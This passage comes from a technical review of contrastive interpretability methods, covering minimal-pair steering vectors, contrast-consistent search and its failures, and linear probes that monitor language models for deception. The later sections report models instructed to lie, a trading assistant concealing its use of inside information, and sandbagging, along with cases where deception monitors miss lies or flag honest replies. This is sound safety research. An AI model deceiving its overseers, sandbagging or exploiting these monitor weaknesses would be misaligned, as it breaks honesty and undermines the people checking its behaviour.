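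The researchers then tested the vectors on unfinished sentences that would normally lead to the other word, such as "The government moved public reserves to the". On the paper's scale from 0 to 2, vectors built from one pair of words averaged 0.66 on sentences like this and 0.18 on unrelated ones. As a baseline, the researchers subtracted one word's input vector, which carries no context, from the other's. This baseline scored 0.21, and in one case the model continued the sentence about public reserves with "bank of the river". The clue lists may have avoided this mistake because they fix the sense of the word, although the vectors built from them also used activations from a later layer.

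The format also worked for behavior. On harmful requests, the clue-list vector scored 1.66 for refusal, while a vector from the more usual pairs of multiple-choice answers scored 1.36. On harmless requests, where a high score means needless refusals, they scored 0.28 and 0.58, respectively. The clue-list vector averaged over three alternatives to refusal (complying, explaining and role-playing), and this wider range may explain some of its advantage.

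### The same edit in words and pictures

Zeng and colleagues built 100 text pairs and 100 image pairs for each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, young versus old, and clean versus dirty. The text pairs put different subjects into a fixed template. For each image pair, they generated a picture and used an image-editing model to make two opposite versions, such as a happier and a sadder version of the same person, with the same pose, framing and background. They checked all the image pairs by eye and redid the failures, which were fewer than 5%.

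They tested whether a vector from one medium could steer the other, using three models that produce both text and images. In UniAR, where this worked best, text vectors had 84% as much effect on images as image vectors did, and image vectors had 74% as much effect on text as text vectors did. Both figures are averages over the eight concepts at the middle layers. Steering with the left-versus-right vector failed in most settings.

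These results partly address a weakness of the text pairs. The template puts the edited word last, and the researchers read the activation at that word. Averaging over 100 subjects removes the differences between subjects, but the resulting vector could still reflect the words "happy" and "sad" as much as the emotions. If it reflected only the words, we would not expect it to make people in pictures look happier. The image pairs have their own confounds, such as mouth shape, but these differ from the confounds in the text. A direction that works in both media is therefore less likely to be a side effect of how one set of pairs was made.

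The transfers also show that a pair that changes one property of the input can change several in the activations. A vector for formal versus colloquial language made the model depict people in more formal clothes. A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts and express uncertainty. The images weren't edited to convey uncertainty, so the model must somehow link it with blurred images.

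### One alternative or several

Drechsel and Herbold compared two ways of choosing the alternative within a fixed context. Their pairwise method takes natural sentences about each of two classes, such as Christian and Muslim, and replaces the relevant word with one from the other class. Their one-sided method uses natural sentences about the target class only and draws the replacement from any other class. Where a concept has no natural counterpart, the replacement can represent its absence, which makes the contrast privative in Trubetzkoy's sense.

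The one-sided method needs fewer directions when there are many classes. Ten religions would need 10 one-sided directions but 45 pairwise ones. In tests on ten language models, the two methods generally performed about equally well on the tasks that allowed both. The detection score was the worst of several figures, including the AUROC against neutral text and the AUROC against the class most easily confused with the target.

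This is weak evidence that the choice of alternative hardly matters, because the tasks had only two or three classes each. When three classes are equally far apart, the vector from one rival to the target has a cosine of 0.87 with the vector from the average of both rivals to the target, so we would expect similar results. A fairer test would use more classes, some of them much closer to the target than others.

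### Whether a minimal pair isolates one concept

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim for the method in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*. Using 104 models, they subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's in each of 150,000 minimal pairs in English, Chinese and Russian. They argued that everything except the point of grammar being tested is guaranteed to cancel. Their results partly support this. In English and Chinese, the activation differences were much more alike between pairs that tested the same point of grammar than between pairs that tested different points.

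But the differences were also slightly more alike when the sentences had similar meanings, which shouldn't happen if meaning cancels completely. The network may combine the edit with its context instead of just adding one to the other, so that part of the difference varies from sentence to sentence. The templates could also be responsible, because pairs that test the same grammar tend to have similar subjects. For example, a set about "himself" and "herself" needs sentences about people.

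Even without such interactions, it is hard to edit only one property. Changing "happy" to "miserable" makes the word rarer and the emotion stronger, while changing it to "not happy" adds a word. "The bride was sad" is less plausible than "The bride was happy", so the two sentences also differ in how surprising they are. The rare-word results from White and Arase don't cover differences in frequency within a pair, which don't cancel, because both sentences in each of their pairs used words from the same frequency range.

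Linguists have made similar complaints about BLiMP. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) stresses that minimal pairs need careful control of length and word frequency, and criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing repetitive structures and implausible meanings. In one BLiMP example, "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" becomes "Rose wasn't boasting Mark". Changing the verb makes the sentence ungrammatical, but it also changes the verb's meaning and frequency.

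In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), the two sentences in an ideal minimal pair express the same underlying message. Their probabilities can then reveal something about grammar, even if the message is unlikely. Existing pairs meet this standard to varying degrees. Pairs for emotion or honesty usually can't, because the edit is meant to change the message. The researcher then has to decide which consequences of the change belong to the concept. For example, having less energy might be part of being sad, or it might be a confound.

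Masking words can test whether a direction depends on them. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares stories about a concept with stories about its antagonist, which are much less closely matched than minimal pairs. For self-preservation, masking the words that revealed the concept produced a direction with a cosine of 0.96 to the original, compared with 0.99 for masking random words. The direction therefore didn't depend much on those words, though the stories could still differ in plot or tone.

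Steering with such vectors still affected the model's vocabulary. When the researchers raised the steering strength from medium to high, the share of words in the model's responses that were typical of the concept stories rose from 2.83% to 3.99%, while the average steering score barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.35. Much of the added effect was apparently on vocabulary.

### What averaging can repair

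Averaging the differences over many pairs reduces the effect of whatever is peculiar to each pair. Suppose each difference is the sum of a concept vector of length 1 and a pair-specific vector of length 3 in a random direction. The difference from a single pair then has a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 with the concept vector. Averaging 100 pairs shrinks the pair-specific part to about 0.3 and raises the cosine to 0.96. This works only if the pairs vary. If all 100 pairs use the same template with different names, averaging cancels the effects of the names but keeps those of the template.

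Averaging doesn't remove a side effect that every edit shares. If each edit also adds the same component of length 0.5 at right angles to the concept, the cosine can't rise above 0.89, however many pairs are averaged. To remove the side effect, the researcher has to vary the edit. For example, if the happy word is more common in half of the pairs and the sad word is more common in the other half, the effect of frequency can cancel out.

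Sometimes no such variation exists. In French, consonants that stop the air completely, such as p, never share a place of articulation with those that let it hiss through, such as f. According to Dresher, Trubetzkoy therefore treated place as the property that distinguishes them, while the linguists Roman Jakobson and John Lotz later chose the way the air flows. Comparing more pairs of French consonants could not settle the question, because the two properties always change together. Cats and dogs pose a similar problem, because replacing a real cat with a real dog changes every trait on which the two species differ.

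Adding more pairs of the same kind also doesn't change which alternative the editor chose. The vector for "bank" built against "treasury" worked reliably on sentences that would otherwise have ended in "treasury". On sentences that would have ended in "lender" or "branch", it made the model switch to some other related word. Averaging in vectors built against other related words raised the steering scores, but the result still depends on which alternatives are included.

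## Contrast-consistent search: finding truth from paired answers

With most minimal pairs, the researcher knows which half has the property. Truth is harder to label, because nobody knows the answer to some questions, and the labels people write for the rest include their mistakes. A probe trained on those labels may learn what people believe instead of what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs pairs but no labels. If a researcher answers a yes-or-no question both ways, one answer must be right and the other wrong, even if nobody knows which. CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that puts the two answers on opposite sides, as a direction for truth would.

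### How the method works

Burns and colleagues gave the model each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activation at the last token. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. A difference of means between all the "Yes" texts and all the "No" texts would capture little besides the difference in the last word. To remove that difference, the researchers normalized the two groups separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. They also rescaled the activations, which mattered less.

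A simple model shows what this leaves. Suppose the activation for question number i is the sum of a part cᵢ from the question, a part y or n from the last word, and a truth vector t, which is added if the text is true and subtracted if it is false. Let sᵢ be 1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The two activations are then

cᵢ + y + sᵢt and cᵢ + n − sᵢt.

If "Yes" is right for half of the questions, t cancels out of both group averages, so subtracting each group's average from its activations removes y and n but keeps t. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation then removes the question too and leaves 2sᵢt, which is 2t when the correct answer is "Yes" and −2t when it is "No".

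A linear probe converts each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Call this number p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss also pushes the smaller probability towards 0.

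Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 would have a total loss of 0.25. To answer the question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, so the answer is "Yes".

Swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss but the opposite answer, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. They also describe a way to decide without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side where this joined statement falls is the false side.

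### The pairs do most of the work

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, which included movie reviews, news topics and commonsense questions. Across five language models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that made the two possible answers equally common. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude a sixth model, which had already trained on nine of the datasets. The probes were also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the models' own answers were.

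One result suggested that a probe could find the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. The researchers put absurd answers before the question, such as "42" for the square root of a banana. In UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers in the same place had much the same effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's drop may have come from the extra text itself rather than from the wrong answers in it. The extra text mostly had little effect on the other models.

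The two losses turned out to matter less than the pairs. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the normalized activations in each pair and found the top principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. In the simple model above, every difference is 2t or −2t, so this direction is t. This method reached 70.1% accuracy. Another method, similar to discriminant analysis but without labels, found a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, and it reached 70.2%. Both are between 98% and 99% of the accuracy of CCS.

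The similarity is not a coincidence. If u and w are the scores of the two halves of a pair along some direction, then

(u − w)² = u² + w² − 2uw.

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A direction along which the differences vary a lot therefore tends to do well on both CCS losses.

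### Any binary feature can satisfy the losses

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any feature that divides the questions into two groups can satisfy the losses perfectly.

The proof uses a feature that has nothing to do with the answer, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. For questions with an even number, the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", and for the others it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both losses are zero, even though the probe's answer depends only on the number of letters.

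This argument covers all conceivable probes, while CCS uses a linear probe on a particular model's activations. Those activations may have no direction that encodes whether the number of letters is even, and if they do, training may not find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The theorem shows that the losses give no reason to expect truth in particular, but only experiments can show what the probes find in practice.

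### Inserted words and stated opinions

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used movie reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The two texts in each pair had the same question, whether a review was positive or negative, but opposite answers. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the other half.

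The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. The top principal component now separated "Banana" from "Shed". CCS results varied with its random starting values, and many of the probes identified the inserted word 100% of the time. Burns and colleagues had trained ten probes each time and kept the one with the lowest loss, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all fifty. Keeping only the lowest-loss probe might have changed the result, but a probe for the inserted word can also have a low loss.

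It is odd that this works, because the inserted word is the same in both halves of the pair. In the simple model, it would be part of cᵢ and cancel. A probe that detected only "Banana" would also give both halves the same score, which makes the consistency loss large. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain the result by supposing that the model also represents combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana".

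Suppose the combination adds a vector k to the first half of a "Banana" pair and subtracts it from the second half, and does the opposite in a "Shed" pair. Let eᵢ be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Since k averages to zero in each group, the normalization doesn't remove it, and the difference between the two halves becomes

2sᵢt + 2eᵢk.

If k is at right angles to t and twice as long, it contributes four times as much variance, so the top principal component points along k instead of t. The interaction between an edit and its context can therefore replace the intended direction here, whereas in the grammatical minimal pairs it would only have added some variation around that direction.

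In a second, more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice, whom everyone agrees with, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One sentence was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and in T5, an older Google model. For a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times.

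If Alice thinks the review is positive, the half of the pair that ends in "positive" agrees with her and the other half doesn't. Agreement with Alice therefore changes within every pair, just as truth does, so the probe could use it to separate the two halves. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may not represent Alice's opinion at all, because it could just detect whether the word given as her opinion matches the word at the end.

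In a third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. The prompt showed this in its examples but did not state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The top principal component still found the correct topic.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. The inserted words and opinions were random, so they were equally common among the right and wrong answers. This means they weren't confounds in the sense used for ordinary probes, and a method with labels could average them out. But a feature can mislead an unsupervised probe even if it is uncorrelated with truth, as long as it differs within the pairs more strongly than truth does.

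### Whether the other features are few and recognizable

Farquhar and colleagues discuss a defence of unsupervised probing that they attribute to Burns. According to this defence, only a few other features will behave like truth, so a researcher could list all the candidates and work out which one represents what the model itself takes to be true. This would still be progress, since choosing among a few directions takes far less information than finding one in a space with thousands of dimensions.

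Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs would be roughly consistent, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. Adding more rules of logic to the losses might therefore eliminate "Banana", but would not eliminate these sets of beliefs.

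The defence also depends on recognizing the right candidate. To tell two candidates apart, we need questions where they disagree and we know the answer. This is easy for truth and Alice's opinion, because we can check the review. Distinguishing what the model takes to be true from what human experts believe is much harder, because the useful questions are the ones the experts get wrong, and those are the questions unsupervised methods were supposed to help with.

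### Normalizing within clusters

If the distracting feature divides the pairs into groups, a researcher can remove it by normalizing each group separately. Within the "Banana" pairs, eᵢ is always 1, so k is part of the average and subtracting the average removes it. Laurito and colleagues turned this into a method that doesn't require knowing what the distracting feature is.

They first average the two activations in each pair. Truth has opposite signs in the two halves, so it cancels in the average, while the inserted word remains. They then cluster the averages and normalize the two halves separately within each cluster. Clustering the individual activations could have grouped true texts together, and normalizing would then have removed truth as well.

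The table shows accuracy on movie reviews for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The "ordinary" columns use the normalization of Burns and colleagues.

| Distraction | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clusters | Top component, ordinary | Top component, clusters | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

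Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but made almost no difference to the top component when the distraction was Alice's opinion. The method also has to find the right clusters, and a distraction that varies gradually, such as how confident a speaker sounds, may not form any.

Laurito and colleagues found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. In Mistral-7B, only a few ordinary CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although her opinion often distracted probes in other models. In three models, they also could not reproduce the result about companies, because the probes found the correct topic with either kind of normalization. How strongly probes are distracted therefore depends on the model and the prompt.

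Clustering didn't make the probes less sensitive to how the prompt framed the question. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, the top component was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 79% of the time when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths. The figures were the same with both kinds of normalization. Farquhar and colleagues had found the same kind of sensitivity in Chinchilla. All the pairs in a set have the same instructions, so there is no inserted feature to remove. The instructions may instead change whose answers the model is representing.

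### Consistency relative to variance

Later work explains why CCS succeeds on some datasets and fails on others. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* tests what each loss contributes, using Meta's Llama-2-7b. Probes trained on statements about which country a city is in were right 99% of the time with both losses, 98% with only the confidence loss and 70% with only the consistency loss. For movie reviews, the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. The consistency loss, which gave the method its name, therefore contributes much less than the confidence loss.

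Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to stop the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But preventing that in other ways, such as fixing the length of the direction, did not make up for removing the loss. The loss also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This matters because when activations hardly vary along a direction, all the scores are close to zero and every pair looks consistent, whatever the direction represents, so consistency is informative only if it is high relative to the variance.

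The paper therefore looks for a direction along which the sum of the two halves of a pair varies little compared with the halves themselves. If u and w are again the scores of the two halves, then

(u + w)² − (u² + w²) = 2uw.

The best direction is therefore the one with the most negative total of uw over all pairs. Scores of 2 and −2 contribute −4, scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contribute only −0.01, and scores of 2 and 2 contribute +4.

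Finding this direction is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that gives an exact answer and needs no random starting point. It produces a list of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. The objective for the top principal component of the differences also contains −2uw, but it adds u² + w², so it can favor a direction with large scores that aren't reliably opposite.

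On the statements about cities, the new method reached 99% both at the answer word and at the period that followed. The top component also reached 99% at the answer word, but it fell to 51% at the period, where the second component reached 97%. The pairs therefore contained the information in both places, but the simplest method, taking the top component, sometimes missed it. This qualifies the earlier finding that the choice of method hardly matters once a researcher has the pairs.

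### Datasets that contain more than one contrast

CCS reached about 99% on cities but only 54% on RTE, a dataset for testing whether one text implies another. The eigenvalues may explain this gap. On product reviews, where CCS did well, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, as we would expect if the pairs differ in one main respect. On datasets where CCS was unreliable, the eigenvalues were closer together, which suggests that the pairs differed in several respects.

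The paper examines one of these datasets, COPA, in detail. Each COPA question gives an event and two sentences, and the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the choices are that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. CCS averaged 59% accuracy at the answer word. The examples with the most extreme scores showed that the first direction measured whether the chosen sentence was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of thirty CCS probes.

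The two choices in COPA often differ in sentiment because people wrote them as realistic events, not because anyone inserted a distraction. For this model, that difference was larger than the difference between plausible and implausible. The paper has no similar case study of RTE, so we don't know what the first direction measured there. The second principal component of the RTE pairs reached 68%, so the activations did contain some information about the answer.

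The eigenvalues can show that a dataset contains several contrasts, but not what those contrasts are. A single large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the method found the intended contrast either, because the strongest contrast can be the wrong one, as it was in the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed".

### Truth and negation

Even simple factual statements can contain more than one contrast. The same paper uses four versions of each statement about a city, affirming or denying that the city is in the right country or the wrong one.

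| Statement | True? | City and country match? | Affirmed or negated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Affirmed |
| Paris is in Spain | No | No | Affirmed |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | Negated |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | No | Negated |

The eigenvalue method found three directions. The first separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the city and country matched, and the third separated affirmed statements from negated ones (polarity). Together they form a shared subspace for truth and polarity, which confirms an earlier finding. The method always produces directions at right angles, so the right angles between these three aren't evidence of anything.

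An affirmed statement is true exactly when its city and country match, so a researcher who compares "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Spain" gets a probe that mixes the truth and match directions. If the two have equal strength, the probe's direction is (1, 1), where the first coordinate is truth and the second is match. An affirmed true statement is at (1, 1) and scores 2, and an affirmed false one is at (−1, −1) and scores −2. But "Paris is not in Spain" is true without a match, so it is at (1, −1) and scores 0. "Paris is not in France" is at (−1, 1) and also scores 0, so the probe can't tell them apart. If the match feature were twice as strong, the probe would score the false negated statement above the true one.

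Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is not in France" gives a different result. Both statements mention the matching country, so the match feature cancels. The statements still differ in truth and in the word "not", and normalizing the affirmed and negated statements separately removes the effect of "not". A negative set of "false statements" can therefore be made in at least two ways, by changing the country or by adding "not", and the two sets lead to different directions.

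Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used negation to check whether CCS probes can separate harmful statements from safe ones. They wrote matched pairs of harmful and safe statements. In one set, they made the pairs by adding or removing "not". They then added "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, which gave four texts per pair. A consistent probe should give similar scores to agreeing with the safe statement and rejecting the harmful one.

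As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This lowered the scores only in models whose activations had clearly separated safe from harmful statements. The probes in those models therefore depended on the meaning of "not" and not just on the presence of an extra word. But the control can't show that they measured harm. If the safe statement in most pairs is the negated one, as in the paper's main example, a probe for negation would pass the same test.

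### Tests on more realistic data

Most datasets in the early experiments favored unsupervised probes because right and wrong answers were equally common, every question had an answer, and truth was often the strongest contrast. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, from February 2026, removes these conditions one at a time. It tests CCS, the top principal component and several other methods, mostly on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

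The first set of tests added strong features other than truth. The models had to choose the better of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. Normalizing within clusters did not noticeably reduce the effect of the professor's opinion, perhaps because agreement with the professor did not divide the averaged pairs into clear clusters.

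The researchers got a similar failure on political statements without inserting anything. The statements had uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the researchers asked in the prompt whether a statement was left-wing, the methods predicted political leaning, as they should. When they asked whether it was correct, nearly all the methods still predicted political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions combined many principal components into one score. In a similar test on news comments, asking about sexual content mostly produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual content.

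The second set of tests used unbalanced training data. The simple model shows why separate normalization depends on balance. If m is the average of sᵢ, normalizing leaves 2(sᵢ − m)t instead of 2sᵢt. When "Yes" is right for half of the questions, m is 0 and the truth term is unchanged. When "Yes" is right for 99% of them, the variance along t falls to about 4% of its value in balanced data. When "Yes" is always right, sᵢ equals m for every question, so the truth term is zero.

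The results only partly matched this prediction. CCS and the top component did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct. When every solution was incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data or better, although the arithmetic predicts failure in both cases. One possible explanation is that the model represents some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, which would leave some variation along t.

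Unbalanced data are likely, because anyone looking for malicious behavior will have far more harmless examples. The paper tests this case with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on the much easier task of judging which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 in the smaller one.

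In the third set of tests, the researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which had no correct label. A good truth probe should give correct and incorrect solutions very different scores and put the value judgments in between. Several methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but scored the value judgments with similar confidence. CCS failed in another way, by separating the mathematics from the politics. The pairs were the same as before, but the other examples in the dataset introduced a stronger contrast than truth. Something similar happened to the supervised truth probes when statements that were neither true nor false switched classes.

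The researchers tried two remedies. One combined the scores of many unsupervised probes, in the hope that some would track truth, and the other added labeled examples from an easier task. Both helped in some of the tests, but neither worked reliably. The results may overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because the researchers used labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true". In the situations the methods are meant for, nobody would have labels to do this or to check whether a probe had found political leaning instead of truth.

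## Probes built to monitor AI systems

Running an activation probe on every reply a model writes takes little compute, which makes probes attractive for monitoring deception. Natural examples of a model deceiving someone are scarce, so researchers usually create them by telling the model to be dishonest. The instructions they give the model for the contrasting honest examples then define what counts as honesty for the probe.

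### One true sentence, two instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe of this kind on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and inserted a true sentence as its reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest animal on earth". Then they changed "honest" to "dishonest" and inserted the same reply. They collected activations at every token of the reply except the last five, so that at each token they used, the sentence could still have ended truthfully or not. They then used logistic regression to predict from these activations which instruction the model had been given.

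This training set contains no deception. The two replies are identical and true, and the model wrote neither. The probe can only learn how an instruction to play a dishonest person changes the activations on the sentence that follows. The researchers hoped this change would reflect an intention to finish the sentence deceptively, but it could also reflect the instruction itself or the character the model is playing.

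Llama itself wrote the replies used to test the probe. In one scenario, the model played a character with a reason to lie. In others, it acted as a trading assistant that had to report to its manager after using inside information, or was instructed to sandbag (underperform on purpose) on questions about dangerous knowledge. The probe separated deceptive from honest replies within each scenario with an AUROC of 0.964 to 0.999.

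A monitor also has to avoid false alarms in ordinary conversations. The researchers therefore set a threshold that only 1% of replies to everyday requests exceeded, and it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. But honest replies in the deception scenarios often exceeded it too. The researchers think the probe responds partly to whether a situation involves deception, or perhaps to whether deception would be useful. The 1% false alarm rate therefore applies only to conversations similar to those everyday requests. A trading assistant that confesses could still set off the alarm, and the high AUROC wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only that lies generally scored higher than honest replies.

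The threshold was also sensitive to the choice of layer. When the researchers read the activations two layers later, the threshold caught almost none of the deceptive trading replies, although the probe still separated them from honest ones fairly well.

### What happens when the instructions change

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* examines which parts of this method matter most. The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, varying the instruction pairs, layers, facts and tokens. They calculated how much of the variation in AUROC was associated with each choice, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

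| What the researchers varied | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the replies | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged over | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The instruction pair clearly mattered most, but these percentages depend on how widely each choice varied. The researchers wrote 57 instruction pairs, some for non-deceptive behavior such as joking, but tried only three layers in Gemma. Testing every layer would probably have given the choice of layer a larger share.

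They interpret the small effect of the facts as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a reply. A simpler explanation is that each fact appears under both instructions, so most of its effect cancels out regardless of what the probe detects. One of the training sets had no facts at all. A probe that detected only the instruction would also be insensitive to the choice of facts.

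The researchers then tested the probes on ten sets of replies that Gemma had written in situations involving deception. The default pair, taken from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, which the researchers chose on a small separate sample, reached 0.721. They also wrote pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Picking the best specific pair for each test set after seeing the results gave a mean of 0.797. The gain varied a lot between test sets.

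| Test set | Default pair | Best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| A game of convincing the user | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An AUROC of 0.374 means the default probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would have given 0.626, so most of the gain on that test set came from correcting this reversed order. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about a software problem before two crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with an instruction to state the opposite of the facts did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe may give truthful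 answers a high score when the role calls for a lie.

The figure of 0.797 is somewhat inflated, because the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it really is. But noise doesn't explain all of it. The pair that scored best of the 16 on half of a test set also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also made a new test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of these sets but was among the top three on only eight.

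These results don't isolate the effect of the negative set, because the honest instruction changes along with the dishonest one. For concealment, the researchers contrast "Conceal how you know things or omit relevant context" with "Be transparent about the basis for your claims". For evasion, the honest side is "Answer directly and concisely", so a rambling reply could look deceptive to the probe. Combining each of the 16 dishonest instructions with each of the 16 honest ones would give 256 probes and show how much each side contributes. This would take little extra work with a difference of means, because the 32 average activations are enough to compute all 256 directions.

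The default probe also flagged many harmless replies that involved writing fiction. Both of its instructions tell the model to pretend, so the effect of pretending should largely cancel. Training therefore doesn't determine how the probe scores an ordinary short story, just as training a probe on happy and sad text doesn't determine how it scores a list of spare parts. A 2024 analysis by Levy, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* cites, similarly concluded that classifiers trained on instruction pairs from the same source seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Including stories and harmless role-play in the negative set would at least train the probe to score them low.

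### Evidence for a shared signal

Probes for six of the 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and white lies, produced scores with pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The researchers conclude that their instructions lead to fewer than 16 distinct directions for an intention to deceive.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, argues that lies have something in common across subjects, languages and models. Nyoma obtained lies by telling a model that the right answer was wrong in a particular story and that it should stay in character, and honest answers by asking plain questions about the same facts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0, and every other combination of the three subjects gave the same result. A probe trained on English lies also reached 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

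Comparing models is harder, because each has its own axes and a direction in one means nothing in another. Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral prompts through three small models and described every other activation in each model by its cosine similarity to the 48 activations those prompts produced. The resulting lists of 48 numbers can be compared across models. Probes trained on one model averaged 0.933 on the others. When the test lies also came from a bluffing game instead of role-play, the average was 0.821.

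Nyoma lists several reasons for caution. The role-play prompts all share a template that begins "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest prompts are short questions, so the perfect scores across subjects could come from the template. The prompts for lies are also longer. Adding filler to the honest prompts didn't change the results across languages, but the score for one transfer between models, from Qwen to Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. It isn't clear whether length had been helping the probe or the filler itself disturbed Phi-3. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and all the lies were told on instruction. When the direction was used for steering, adding it never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth.

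The bluffing game partly addresses the concern about the template, but it is still a game in which the model says false things on purpose. None of the comparisons includes honest replies that involve fiction, the kind of reply on which the instruction-pair probe raised false alarms. In the role-play data, fiction is part of the positive set.

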